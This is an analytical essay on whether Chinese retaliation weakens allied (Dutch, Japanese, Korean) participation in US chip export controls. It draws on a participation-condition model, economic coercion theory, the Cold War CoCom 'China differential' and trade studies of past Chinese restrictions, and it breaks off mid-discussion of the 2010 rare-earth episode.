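# Chinese retaliation and the durability of allied chip export controls

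## The chip controls, the countries that must agree, and China's means of retaliation

Chip export controls require firms to get a government licence before selling certain semiconductors, or the machines that make them, to foreign buyers. The United States has used them since October 2022 to slow China's progress in artificial intelligence (AI) and military computing. It cannot do this alone, because firms in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany produce much of the world's supply of advanced chips and the equipment and materials used to make them. American officials have therefore pressed allied governments for coordinated controls, in which several supplier countries restrict exports of chips or chipmaking equipment in parallel, each under its own law.

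China can retaliate against an ally that joins the controls because it refines most of the world's rare earths, 17 metals used in magnets, motors, weapons and chipmaking equipment, and buys large amounts of foreign crops, chemicals and machinery. Retaliation here means a penalty that China imposes or threatens in response to another state's policy. It is hard to establish how far retaliation has weakened allied support for the controls, partly because the same governments had other reasons to hold back and tend to give several at once.

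### Why no country can withhold chips alone

AI developers train large models on thousands of specialised processors running in parallel, and each generation of chips does more of that work for the same power and space. The US military argument for controls starts from these gains. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, reasoned that advanced chips let engineers fit computing power into autonomous weapons and build the machines that run large AI models. It reasoned that these models could speed up battlefield intelligence and make it easier to develop cyberweapons or biological weapons. Most uses of chips are civilian, however, and some critics think Washington has exaggerated the security case, an objection that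 Nordin (2023) discusses in *EU-U.S. Convergence on China Chip Sanctions*.

Making a chip takes hundreds of steps, many of which repeat a short cycle. A deposition machine lays a thin film on a silicon wafer, a lithography machine prints a pattern on it with light, and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the film. ASML, a Dutch company, dominates advanced lithography and is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. The American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research compete with Japan's Tokyo Electron in deposition and etching, and KLA, also American, specialises in inspection. ASML depends on two German suppliers, Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers, and Japanese companies make many of the chemicals that chip factories use. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* attributes 41 percent of the equipment industry's value added in 2024 to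 the United States, 24 percent to Europe and 24 percent to Japan.

The chips come largely from East Asia. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the leading AI processors, which Nvidia and others design. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to an AI processor fast enough to keep it busy.

Only the Netherlands supplies EUV machines, so the Dutch government could deny them to China by itself. But if only American firms stop selling deposition and etching tools, a Chinese factory can often buy them from Japan's Tokyo Electron. These replacement sales, known as backfill, cost American companies revenue without leaving China much worse off. MIT Center for International Studies' *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* goes further, arguing that Washington cannot substantially slow China without the allies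 that make memory and equipment.

### The controls since October 2022

Chinese factories have had no access to extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines since 2019. They could still buy deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which are one generation behind and print through a film of water. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, used DUV equipment to show that it could make a 7-nanometre chip comparable to what TSMC had made in 2018. Nordin points out that a working sample is a long way from profitable mass production, but the result showed that the gap was smaller than outsiders had assumed.

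On 7 October 2022 BIS issued much broader rules. They required licences to sell China high-performance chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making advanced chips. They also required American citizens and firms to get a licence before helping advanced Chinese chip factories, even with wholly foreign products. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, described the rules in *The Post-October 7 World* as a break with nearly three decades of American trade policy. Nvidia kept selling China slightly slower chips that fell outside the limits, and BIS tightened the limits in October 2023.

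The main allied rules date from 2023. American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached a tentative agreement that January but did not disclose its terms, and the Dutch and Japanese governments announced their plans in March. In July, Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment under a 1949 foreign exchange and trade law. The Dutch rule took effect in September and covered advanced DUV machines. It is based on the EU regulation on dual-use items, which are goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses. An article of that regulation lets a member state restrict unlisted items for reasons of public security. Neither country's rule mentions China.

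These controls were narrower than the American ones. Dutch and Japanese citizens could still assist advanced Chinese factories, according to the former US export control official Kevin Wolf, quoted in CSIS's comparison of export laws, *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*. He also noted that neither country blacklisted Chinese chip firms or specifically restricted supplies to China's own toolmakers. The delay between announcement and enforcement also gave China time to import equipment. It imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan.

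American negotiators spent much of 2024 on the remaining gaps, above all servicing. *China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls* (Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki, 2024) reports that they wanted ASML and Tokyo Electron to stop repairing restricted machines already in China, work that US firms could no longer do. On 2 December 2024 BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, extended its controls to more foreign-made equipment and added 140 companies to the Entity List, its register of foreign parties to which exporters may not sell controlled goods without a licence. *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), a memo from the next day by the consultancy The Asia Group, says that Japan and the Netherlands received carve-outs from the new rules and that Washington expected them to announce related controls in exchange.

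Later rounds of American controls have been less steady. In September 2025 BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. It suspended the extension that November under the Busan truce, an October 2025 arrangement in which the US and China each suspended some of their export controls. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department tightened controls again in November 2026 with rules against [remote use of advanced American chips and servers].

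### The foreign direct product rule

Dutch law ordinarily governs the export of a Dutch machine from the Netherlands, but the foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to foreign-made goods produced with US technology. BIS applies the rule through a product test and a destination test, and a sale needs an American licence only if it meets both.

Under the December 2024 version, a foreign machine in one of the listed equipment categories can meet the product test in three ways. Its maker may have used specified US technology or software directly. The plant that built it may rely on a major piece of equipment that itself derives from US technology. Or the machine may contain a component from such a plant. The third way covers many machines, because American tools are so common in chip factories that BIS told exporters to presume that any integrated circuit qualifies, and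 a modern chipmaking machine contains many of them. The destination test is met if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that the machine is going to China or another country under a US arms embargo. A second variant of the rule applies instead when certain companies on the Entity List are party to the deal.

So an etching machine designed and built in Japan could need an American licence because of one Taiwanese chip in its control unit. BIS avoided this for its closest partners by exempting exports from a list of countries, and it offered exemptions to others that adopt equivalent equipment controls. South Korea was not on the list, so, as CSIS notes, the rule applied to South Korean equipment and memory even when sold from South Korea.

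Japan's experience offers a practical argument for extending controls to goods made abroad. In 2019 Japan required licences for several chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea, and Japanese firms moved production of those chemicals to their South Korean subsidiaries. Japanese law did not cover goods made outside Japan, so the restriction lost much of its force. The World Bank analysed the episode, and CSIS treats it as a warning about allied controls on China.

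Allied governments nonetheless regard the rule as "draconian," as Leonard and colleagues put it. It lets officials in Washington decide whether a company in one country can sell to a customer in another, and the exporting country's government has no say. European leaders were already wary because earlier American laws had forced European companies to comply. *Time to Rethink Export Controls for Strengthened US-EU Cooperation*, from the Brussels trade policy institute ECIPE, adds the commercial objection that unilateral controls push foreign chip companies to look for substitutes for American components. If enough of them succeed, the rule will cover fewer sales.

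American pressure can also be convenient for an ally. About six months after the October 2022 rules, the historian Miller argued in *U.S. allies are on board for China chip tech controls after all* that allied governments had partly shielded themselves from Chinese retaliation by letting Washington take the public lead. Such a government may complain about American methods while its security officials welcome the result.

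### China's three means of retaliation

By CSIS's count, China has passed at least five laws since 2020 that give it economic weapons. Some of the newer provisions copy American ones. Much of the evidence on how China uses these laws comes from its state media, which are reliable on what a ministry has announced but not on the effects of those measures.

Supply denial is retaliation by withholding something the target buys from China. China usually does this through a commerce ministry notice that makes exporters of a mineral apply for licences, which officials can grant, delay or refuse. The ministry can also target a single country, as in its Announcement No. 46 of 2024, which barred, in principle, exports to the United States of dual-use items related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials. That ban is suspended until 27 January 2027, according to People's Daily Online's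 *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). China can also target individual companies through its export control list, to which it added 16 American entities in April 2025.

China can use import restrictions to block or tax what the target sells to it. These can take the form of extra tariffs, anti-dumping duties, food-safety and quarantine notices, or security investigations. In August 2026, China opened a national security investigation into imports of printing and copying equipment in response to measures by two US agencies. *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (Global Times, 2026) describes the package that included this investigation. China had earlier restricted imports of Australian wine and Canadian canola in disputes that were not about chip controls.

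Market exclusion targets a firm's business inside China through blacklists, procurement bans or regulatory action. The formal instrument is the unreliable entity list. In April 2025 China added 11 American entities to it, barring them from trade with China and new investment there, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). Regulators can get a similar result under ordinary law. In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China banned the American memory maker Micron from key infrastructure, citing network security risks. Because such a decision takes the form of a technical finding, the firm's government will struggle to prove that it was retaliation.

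The targets in these cases were American, but they show allies what they might face. Several of the measures are now suspended. Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, reports that in November 2026 Beijing extended the suspension of tariffs, export controls on the 16 entities and restrictions on the 11 by only two months. Beijing can bring the measures back by letting the suspension lapse, without drafting anything new.

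### How a threat could change an ally's decision

To weaken coordinated controls, a threat of retaliation must first raise the cost that an ally expects from joining or tightening a control. That expected cost depends on the likely damage and on the chance that China acts, so a risk-neutral government would treat a one-in-five chance of losing $10 billion the same as a certain loss of $2 billion. The firms that would bear the damage must then lobby their government, and the government must respond by refusing, narrowing or delaying the control, or by dropping one it already has.

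The early part of this sequence took place in Japan in 2024. Chinese officials warned Tokyo against further equipment curbs, and Toyota told Japanese officials privately that it feared for its supply of minerals. The controls would have reduced Tokyo Electron's sales, but Toyota, as a carmaker, stood to lose only if China retaliated. When a company outside the chip industry lobbies against a chip control, it is fairly good evidence that the company fears retaliation.

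Lobbying need not make a government back down, though. American and Japanese officials responded in part by working on a plan to secure mineral supplies, so that Japan could go ahead. A government may also doubt the threat. Miller wrote that cutting off rare earths would hurt Beijing as much as the United States, and noted that China had not retaliated in the first six months. The Micron ban and licensing of gallium and germanium exports came soon afterwards, which weakens his conclusion that Beijing had decided to go along with the controls. But neither step was a full embargo, so it remains unclear how much an ally should fear retaliation.

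The number of times China carried out its threats does not measure their effect. If a threat persuades an ally at once, there is no retaliation to count. Public silence is also ambiguous, because a government that supports a control may adopt it quietly to avoid attention.

### Telling retaliation apart from other reasons

The most direct test of attribution is whether Chinese officials link the harm to the policy, as they sometimes do openly. A day after the American announcement on remote access in November 2026, the commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China's ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, said that Dutch alignment with the United States would "not be without consequences". The gallium and germanium controls of July 2023 are less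 clear. They applied to all countries, and the foreign ministry presented them as normal regulation of dual-use items. Wei Jianguo, a former vice-minister of commerce, tied them to American technology curbs and called them a beginning, but a former official's statement is weaker evidence than a ministry's. Even an explicit official threat is evidence only of what Beijing wanted, since the ally may have ignored it.

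China's export bans of December 2024 came one day after the American rule, according to the full title of Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), and coincidence is not a plausible explanation. The causes of allied decisions are seldom so clear from their timing. While Tokyo was considering the Chinese warning in September 2024, Japan's prime minister was about to resign and the United States was two months from an election, and either could have delayed a deal.

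The hardest part of judging whether fear of Chinese retaliation shaped an ally's policy is working out what the ally would have done anyway. In November 2022, before China had retaliated against anyone over the October rules, the Dutch trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher said that the Netherlands would not simply copy American policy on ASML, so Dutch reluctance had some other source, at least at the start. Japan had its own security reasons to restrict equipment, and Miller thought this an easy step for a government that had just decided to double defence spending. The EU has no equivalent of the Entity List, so the absence of a Dutch blacklist of Chinese chip firms is weak evidence that the Dutch feared retaliation. CSIS cautions against relying too heavily on this legal explanation, because the Netherlands and Japan imposed their 2023 controls under existing powers.

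Three rival explanations for allied reluctance recur. One is lost sales, the revenue a control takes away even if Beijing does not retaliate. China accounted for 29 percent of the world market for chipmaking equipment around the time of the first American rules. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+, reports that a single American bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML sales at risk. Lost sales also include orders that customers move to Chinese toolmakers because they fear the next control, unless the Chinese government ordered the switch as a punishment.

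Sovereignty is another reason for allies to object. The proposed MATCH Act of 2026 would extend American equipment controls to allied suppliers whose governments do not adopt comparable ones. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands would not let others dictate its policies, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). A government with this objection might accept the same restriction under its own law, but one that feared retaliation would probably still resist, since China could punish it either way.

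The remaining explanation is that allies may hesitate to accept losses for a policy that Washington could abandon. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first suspended its affiliates rule for a year, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* adds that BIS has sharply reduced staff contact with foreign governments and lost experienced negotiators. This explanation overlaps with retaliation more than the other two do, because the American suspension was part of a truce in which China suspended measures of its own. If Chinese pressure helped to produce that truce, and the truce made allies doubt Washington, then retaliation against the United States may have weakened allied support without any threat to the allies.

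## Models of when an ally stays in a joint control, and the Cold War precedent

A government deciding whether to restrict exports of chipmaking machines has to weigh military advantage, company revenue, relations with Washington and the chance of a Chinese penalty. A formal model puts these on one scale and shows which combinations lead to which decision. A simple model for this case is the participation condition, under which an ally joins a control only if it expects to gain more by joining than by staying out.

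### The participation condition

The ally joins if

S + U > L + pR − C

S is the security the ally gains from its own participation, and U is the American penalty it avoids by joining. L is the cost of its firms' lost sales. R is the harm from Chinese retaliation, and p is the chance that joining provokes it. C is any compensation the ally receives, such as a subsidy or a guaranteed supply of minerals.

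Suppose a hypothetical ally has S = 3, U = 1.5, L = 2, R = 10 and C = 0, in billions of dollars a year. Joining the control is worth 4.5 to it. If the chance of retaliation is 0.2, the expected cost is 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4, and the ally joins. If the chance is 0.3, the expected cost is 5, and the ally leaves. Compensation of 1 would lower that cost to 4, and the ally would rejoin.

In this example, the ally changes its mind because the chance of retaliation, p, rises by ten percentage points, even though China has not yet withheld or blocked anything. The ally breaks even at p = (S + U + C − L) / R, which is 0.25 without compensation and 0.35 with it. Joint countermeasures, which the political scientist Victor Cha calls collective resilience, are meant to lower p rather than raise compensation, C.

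The condition also covers the other explanations for allied reluctance. Ordinary lost sales are L. Doubt that Washington will keep the control in place lowers S, because a control that may end in two years provides less security. It also lowers U if the ally expects the American penalty to lapse too. The condition has no separate term for sovereignty, but a government that suffers politically at home for seeming to obey Washington could subtract that harm from U. An outsider who sees only that the ally left cannot tell which of these terms changed.

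### How one exit can cause another

S depends on what other suppliers do. Suppose a rival country's firms backfill and the ally's S falls from 3 to 1. Joining is now worth 2.5 and still costs 4 at p = 0.2, so the ally leaves unless compensation exceeds 1.5. The ally now breaks even at a 0.05 chance of retaliation, down from 0.25.

This can set off a chain of departures. Suppose two allies have the original numbers, except that China threatens ally A more heavily, so A faces p = 0.3 and B faces p = 0.2. B would stay as long as A did. But A leaves and its firms backfill, which lowers B's S to 1, so B leaves too, although the threat to B hasn't changed. Slightly more than 0.5 in compensation would have kept A, but keeping B after A leaves takes more than 1.5. B's officials could truthfully say that B left because the control no longer worked, so anyone who inferred the causes from official statements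 would miss the retaliation that started the chain.

The example probably understates the effect, because A's firms would also take customers from B's firms and raise B's lost sales. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* gives both the leak and the lost customers as Congress's reasons for coordinating controls. The size of the fall in S is invented, and finding out how much backfill occurs requires estimates of sales and capacity.

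### Where a dominant supplier's power comes from

China and America can each threaten to stop supplying an ally with something unless it complies. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models this kind of threat. A foreign firm can either meet the demands of a dominant country, called a hegemon, and keep buying its goods, or refuse and lose access to them. The most the hegemon can demand is therefore the difference between the firm's profit with those goods and its profit without them, and this difference is the hegemon's power.

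A hegemon can widen the difference between its own goods and the alternatives by making its goods more attractive or the alternatives worse. Clayton and colleagues suggest that this gives China a reason to subsidise its manufactured exports. Cheap exports discourage other countries from building their own factories, so China can later threaten to do more damage by withholding the goods.

Power also depends on the hegemon's share of supply. Suppose that a country buys an input from several foreign suppliers and spends a share ω of the total on the hegemon's version. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily buyers switch between suppliers when relative prices change. If the hegemon withdraws, the price of the foreign basket rises by the factor

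(1 / (1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1))

The formula follows from the standard price index for goods with a constant elasticity of substitution, which adds up a term for each supplier and raises the sum to the power 1/(1 − σ). Each term is proportional to the supplier's share of spending, so removing the hegemon multiplies the sum by 1 − ω and the index by (1 − ω)^(1/(1 − σ)), the factor above. The table shows this factor for two elasticities.

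| Share of foreign supply withheld | Price multiple (σ = 2) | Log of price multiple (σ = 2) | Price multiple (σ = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.69 | 1.15 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 1.20 | 1.27 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 2.30 | 1.58 |
| 99% | 100.0 | 4.61 | 2.51 |

With an elasticity of 2, a hegemon whose share falls from 90 to 70 percent loses 1.10 on the log scale, about twice what it loses between 70 and 50 percent. At a share of 100 percent, the price would be infinite. With the elasticity that Clayton and colleagues assume for goods in general, shown in the last column, even a 90 percent share raises the price by only 58 percent. A dominant share is dangerous mainly when buyers have trouble switching, as a carmaker might if it had designed a motor around one grade of magnet.

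These figures measure the price rise for one basket of imports, not the loss to a whole economy. That loss also depends on how much the country spends on the input and what share of it is domestic. If the country makes half its own supply, and the elasticity of substitution between home and foreign versions is 2, then losing 90 percent of the foreign supply multiplies the overall price by 1.8 instead of 10. So a country can gain a lot of security by diversifying a few inputs. Clayton and colleagues make the same point about global finance, where a fall in the American-led coalition's control from 90 to 80 percent would mean "an enormous loss of power".

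Using 2019 data, the paper estimates that almost all of China's power over other countries comes from goods, while finance is an important source of American power. The main estimates combine all goods and non-financial services, which the paper acknowledges can hide Chinese control of narrower inputs such as rare earths. The estimates are therefore a poor guide to R for an ally that fears losing magnets in particular.

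The formula also applies when the allies are the dominant supplier and China is the buyer. The United States, Europe and Japan contributed 41, 24 and 24 percent of the chipmaking equipment industry's value added in 2024, according to the American Action Forum. If all three withheld equipment and the elasticity were 2, the log price rise for China would be 2.21. Without Japan it would be 1.05. Japan's participation would add 1.16 if the United States and Europe were already withholding equipment, but 0.52 if only the United States were. These figures are illustrative, because value added is not the same as sales to China and no other machine can replace an extreme-ultraviolet one. But they suggest why S fell in the earlier example, since each ally's contribution is worth less once another has left.

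### Why uncoordinated self-protection fragments trade

In the model, governments first set policy for their own firms, the hegemon then makes its demands, and production comes last. A government that expects coercion can therefore prepare by subsidising a domestic alternative to the hegemon's goods or restricting those goods, so that its firms have less to lose by refusing the demands.

Each government protects itself for its own benefit and ignores the effect on others. Clayton and colleagues' main example is a payment system that works better the more countries use it. When one country leaves, the system becomes less useful to the rest, which gives them more reason to leave. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". In the simplest version of the model, the hegemon would take all the gains from the shared system, so every country cuts itself off completely. All of them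 would have been better off with no hegemon and no self-protection. The general version shows the same tendency in a less extreme form. By the same logic, five allies that each built a small rare-earth refinery would be safer than before but would pay more than if they had shared a large one.

The hegemon loses too, and Clayton and colleagues show that it can do better by committing itself to limited demands. This matters for U, the American penalty, because a threat to apply the foreign direct product rule may persuade an ally to join this year, but it also encourages the ally's firms to design products without American parts, which weakens later threats.

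Two features of the model limit what it can show about chip controls. It has only one hegemon, while the Netherlands and Japan face pressure from two, in opposite directions. It also assumes that the hegemon loses nothing by punishing a firm that refuses, because each firm is too small to matter. China would lose substantial revenue by cutting off a customer the size of Japan, and might hesitate. The model can therefore help estimate the size of R, but not p.

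### Networks, expected conflict and institutions

Political scientists have studied similar threats as "weaponized interdependence", a term Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced in a 2019 article. They argued that much of the world's money, data and production passes through a few network hubs, and that states with legal authority over those hubs can exploit them in two ways. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (Gurney, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarises these as watching what passes through a hub (the panopticon effect) and cutting others off from it (the chokepoint effect). American software and tools are a hub of this kind in chipmaking, and Chinese refineries are one for rare earths. An export licensing system can serve both purposes if applicants have to tell officials who will use the goods.

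Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, object that holding a chokepoint is different from keeping a coalition together around it. The leading country is tempted to extend its sanctions beyond what the chokepoint requires. Its partners then become reluctant to enforce them, and over the years the target finds ways around them. On this view, an ally's support can weaken because the control has expanded, even if the ally's fear of China and its view of the original control have not changed.

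Gurney and colleagues object that these theories treat a state as a single actor. In Japan, Tokyo Electron would lose the sales, while Toyota feared the retaliation, and a government may listen to one more than the other. Kaempfer and Lowenberg (1988) had already modelled sanctions as a contest between domestic interest groups, in which the political effect depends on who bears the cost. In Gurney and colleagues' model, foreign pressure works through a country's firms and citizens until the government identifies its source and pushes back. An open Chinese threat could therefore make an ally more resistant where a quiet one would have swayed it. The model assumes this reaction, and Gurney and colleagues have tried it only in simulations, not on real disputes.

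Daniel Drezner's theory of sanctions starts from how much future conflict two governments expect. Rivals impose sanctions on each other readily, but the target concedes little because a concession now would weaken it in the next dispute. Friends concede more easily. If this is right, Chinese pressure should win fewer concessions from Japan, which expects further disputes with Beijing, than from the Netherlands, even if the economic damage is the same. American pressure should work fairly well on both countries.

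Lisa Martin found in *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) that other countries joined sanctions more readily when the leading country bore heavy costs and worked through an international institution. Both made its commitment more believable. Drezner later argued that the main weakness is enforcement, because governments agree to a measure and then backslide under pressure at home unless an institution helps hold them to it.

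Chip controls meet only part of this standard. American toolmakers have borne a real cost by giving up Chinese sales, but Washington has also suspended some of its own rules. The controls also lack a strong institution. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main multilateral body for dual-use exports, has 42 participating countries, including Russia, and lets each decide what to license. Lind and Mastanduno add that China is neither a member nor an agreed target.

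### CoCom and the China differential

These models can be tested against the Cold War, for which the records are unusually good. From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted strategic exports to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. CoCom was an informal arrangement without a treaty, and its members negotiated lists of banned technologies in Paris. During the Korean War they set up a parallel committee, ChinCom, with stricter limits on trade with China than with the Soviet Union. The gap between the two sets of limits, called the "China differential", widened in 1954 when CoCom shortened the Soviet list.

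The Soviet bloc could undermine the differential by buying goods and passing them on to China. CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957) estimated that ending it would benefit China by about $35 million a year if the United States kept its own embargo. That was about 9 percent of China's recorded imports from the non-communist world in 1956. China would save on roundabout transport and on the premiums it paid for clandestine purchases, but it would gain little access to goods it could not already get, so S in the participation condition was small.

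Allies could also see one another's goods reaching China. In the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 1244 from Geneva*, an American diplomat reported a complaint from Japan's ambassador that West European firms were selling controlled items, such as galvanized sheets, to China through the Soviet bloc while Japan was practically shut out. This backfill by fellow members gave Japan a reason to want the control relaxed.

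British industry wanted the trade, and the British government told Washington so. In April 1957, *Letter From the British Ambassador (Caccia) to the Deputy Under Secretary* passed on a motion supported by more than 100 members of Parliament. The motion deplored the damage to British exports and endorsed an appeal from the Federation of British Industries. The complaint concerned L, and the letter does not mention Chinese retaliation.

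American pressure had kept Britain in the joint control for some time. In December 1955 the US secretary of state, Dulles, warned Harold Macmillan, then foreign secretary, that unilateral action would bring "collapse of the entire cooperative structure" and ill feeling between the two countries (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*). Macmillan agreed to wait for talks. In January 1956 Britain told Washington that it wanted to eliminate the whole differential within a year, according to the CIA's *Summary Report and Recommendations*. In April 1957 an opposition MP asked in the Commons for any reason "other than American insistence" to keep the restrictions, and the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, put off his answer until later that day (Hansard, 1957).

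But the formal American penalty was not very credible. The Battle Act allowed President Eisenhower to cut off aid to five European allies, including Britain, for shipping some $6 million of strategic material to communist countries. TIME reported that he declined, partly because doing so would have harmed American security. An ally that Washington needs for other purposes can take such a threat less seriously.

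Allied governments loosened the embargo before any of them left it. ChinCom allowed exceptions for individual shipments, and Kalijarvi (1957, *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs (Kalijarvi)*) reported that these rose from $3 million in 1954 to $10 million in 1955 and more than $79 million in 1956. The 1956 figure equaled about two-fifths of ChinCom members' recorded sales to China that year. For many of these shipments, a member only had to notify the others afterwards. A yes-or-no participation condition misses this kind of erosion because every ally is still formally a member.

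In May 1957 France proposed ending the differential, the stricter controls on trade with China than with the Soviet bloc, within a year. The United States offered a shorter list with tighter enforcement. Washington and most other members supported a compromise, but Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal rejected it. On 30 May Lloyd announced that Britain would apply the same lists to China as to the Soviet bloc. According to Hansard, when asked whether others would do the same, he said he thought they had "waited to hear" the British position and he expected most to follow. Most did so that year.

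This is weaker evidence for the chain of exits in the invented example than it seems, because seven governments had already objected to the differential in principle and France had proposed ending it before Britain acted. Britain's exit may have lowered the value of the embargo for the others, or just spared them from being the first to defy Washington. The American response gave them little to fear. Within a week, Eisenhower said publicly that he saw little advantage in maintaining the differential, according to an editorial note to Macmillan (1957), *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*. The United States nonetheless kept its own embargo on China, and Huang, in *American Business and the China Trade Embargo in the 1950s*, finds that American businesses that asked for a review after 1957 got no concrete change.

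Britain kept its embargo on everything that was also banned for the Soviet bloc, and CoCom lasted another 37 years, despite Dulles's warning that the structure would collapse. The allies gave up the part of the control that reduced their trade and that China could already get around.

China was retaliating during these years, so 1957 is not a perfectly clean case of erosion without retaliation. According to the CIA memorandum, Beijing withheld coal and iron ore from Japan to make it drop the ChinCom controls, and applied counter-pressure by buying rubber in more expensive markets outside ChinCom's reach. Dropping its restrictions on trade with Japan might have earned China as much as $50 million a year, more than the $35 million it stood to gain from the end of the differential. Beijing was evidently willing to forgo that income to keep up the pressure. Yet Japan, which was losing the coal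 and ore, only reserved its position in the May talks, while Britain acted first and gave commercial reasons. Retaliation may have added to Japan's discontent, but it does not explain Britain's decision to break the common front, for which lost sales and a leaky control were reason enough.

Lind and Mastanduno think cooperation is harder now than in the Cold War because the Soviet Union threatened most allies more directly than China does and traded much less with them. The United States also has more at stake in security than its partners do, while the partners have more trade at risk. Even during the Cold War, firms cheated. In 1987 American analysts noticed unexpectedly advanced, quiet propellers on Soviet submarines, and a later US investigation found that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machinery in breach of CoCom's rules. Frustrated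 with allied enforcement, Washington also applied its own controls extraterritorially, which caused political crises with the allies. Sovereignty objections like those now common in Europe therefore long predate Chinese retaliation.

### The size of S and p

Historians still cannot say how much security CoCom provided. Lind and Mastanduno cite a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain, the Pentagon official in charge of export controls, that restrictions on electronics had helped to give the United States a lead of two to five years. Mountain had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and the CIA reported soon afterwards that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. Lind and Mastanduno suspect that the inefficiency of the Soviet economy mattered most, since it struggled to use even the technology it obtained. China has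 been much better at using the technology it obtains.

In the invented example, if S is somewhere between 1 and 5, the break-even chance of retaliation in the participation condition is somewhere between 5 and 45 percent. Even an analyst who knew every other number exactly could not say whether a 20 percent chance of retaliation would make the ally leave.

The chance of retaliation is no easier to estimate. Beijing's decision depends on how much retaliating would hurt China, how many allies act together and whether it expects them to give way. Past cases of retaliation are a biased guide because they leave out threats that worked and never had to be carried out. An analyst can also make almost any decision look rational by choosing values of S and p after the event. Telling the explanations apart requires cases in which one term changed while the others stayed roughly constant, such as a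 Chinese embargo that hit one exporting country and spared its competitors.

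## Trade studies of earlier Chinese restrictions, from rare earths to canola

Between 2010 and 2025, China restricted trade with at least six American allies (Japan, Norway, South Korea, Australia, Lithuania and Canada) in disputes unrelated to chip controls. In most cases it targeted one country and spared its competitors, so researchers can estimate how much the target would have traded without the restriction. This gives a rough measure of R, the harm from retaliation in the participation condition. It is harder to establish whether the harm changed the target's policy, because governments rarely admit to giving way.

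### How trade gets around a restriction

When China stops buying from one country, it usually buys from another, whose former customers then need a new supplier. Economists call this trade diversion. Suppose Australian farmers sell barley to China for $250 a tonne until Beijing imposes a prohibitive duty. Chinese brewers switch to French barley, and Saudi buyers who used to import from France buy from Australia instead, at $225 a tonne. Australia's barley exports to China have fallen by 100 percent, but its farmers have lost only 10 percent of their revenue. A study that measured only trade between the two countries would exaggerate the damage tenfold.

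Goods can also reach China through a third country, and producers can sometimes switch to something that China still accepts. These adjustments are harder if China buys most of the world's exports of a product, if the product spoils quickly or depends on a brand, or if rival exporters can expand fast enough to supply the other markets too. When China withholds a supply instead, the target has to find another seller or learn to use less before its stocks run out.

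### Rare earths and Japan in 2010

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese coast guard ships near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. Japan arrested the captain and on 19 September extended his detention. Two days later, Japanese companies began reporting that rare earths bound for Japan were stuck in Chinese ports. Japan released the captain on 25 September, but traders complained of delays until mid-November, according to Wang, Cook and Teixeira in *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*. Beijing denied at the time imposing an embargo, and researchers still disagree about whether it did.

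Evenett and Fritz (2023), in *The Scramble for Critical Raw Materials*, found no sign in United Nations trade data of the alleged 2010 Chinese embargo on rare-earth exports to Japan. A chart in a 2012 report to the US Congress had shown these exports falling sharply in October and November 2010. Evenett and Fritz note that Japan's imports fell just as sharply at least three more times by 2013, when nobody alleged an embargo. They also calculated Japan's share of China's rare-earth sales to the G7, the EU and Australia for each month from 2010 to 2019, and divided it by Japan's median share. A change in world prices affects all importers at once, so it should leave the shares roughly the same. An embargo against Japan alone should push its ratio far below 1. Such drops were rare for the EU and every G7 member, including Japan, but frequent for Australia, which buys very little.

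This test could easily miss a short or partial embargo. Japan normally took about half of the group's purchases. If everyone else's imports held steady, Japan's would have to fall by two-thirds in a month to halve its share. They would have to fall by 86 percent to bring its share down to a quarter of normal, the threshold that Evenett and Fritz emphasise. A halt that began on 21 September could not have cut September's total that much. If China also delayed some shipments to Europe and the United States, as traders reported, Japan's share would have fallen less or not at all.

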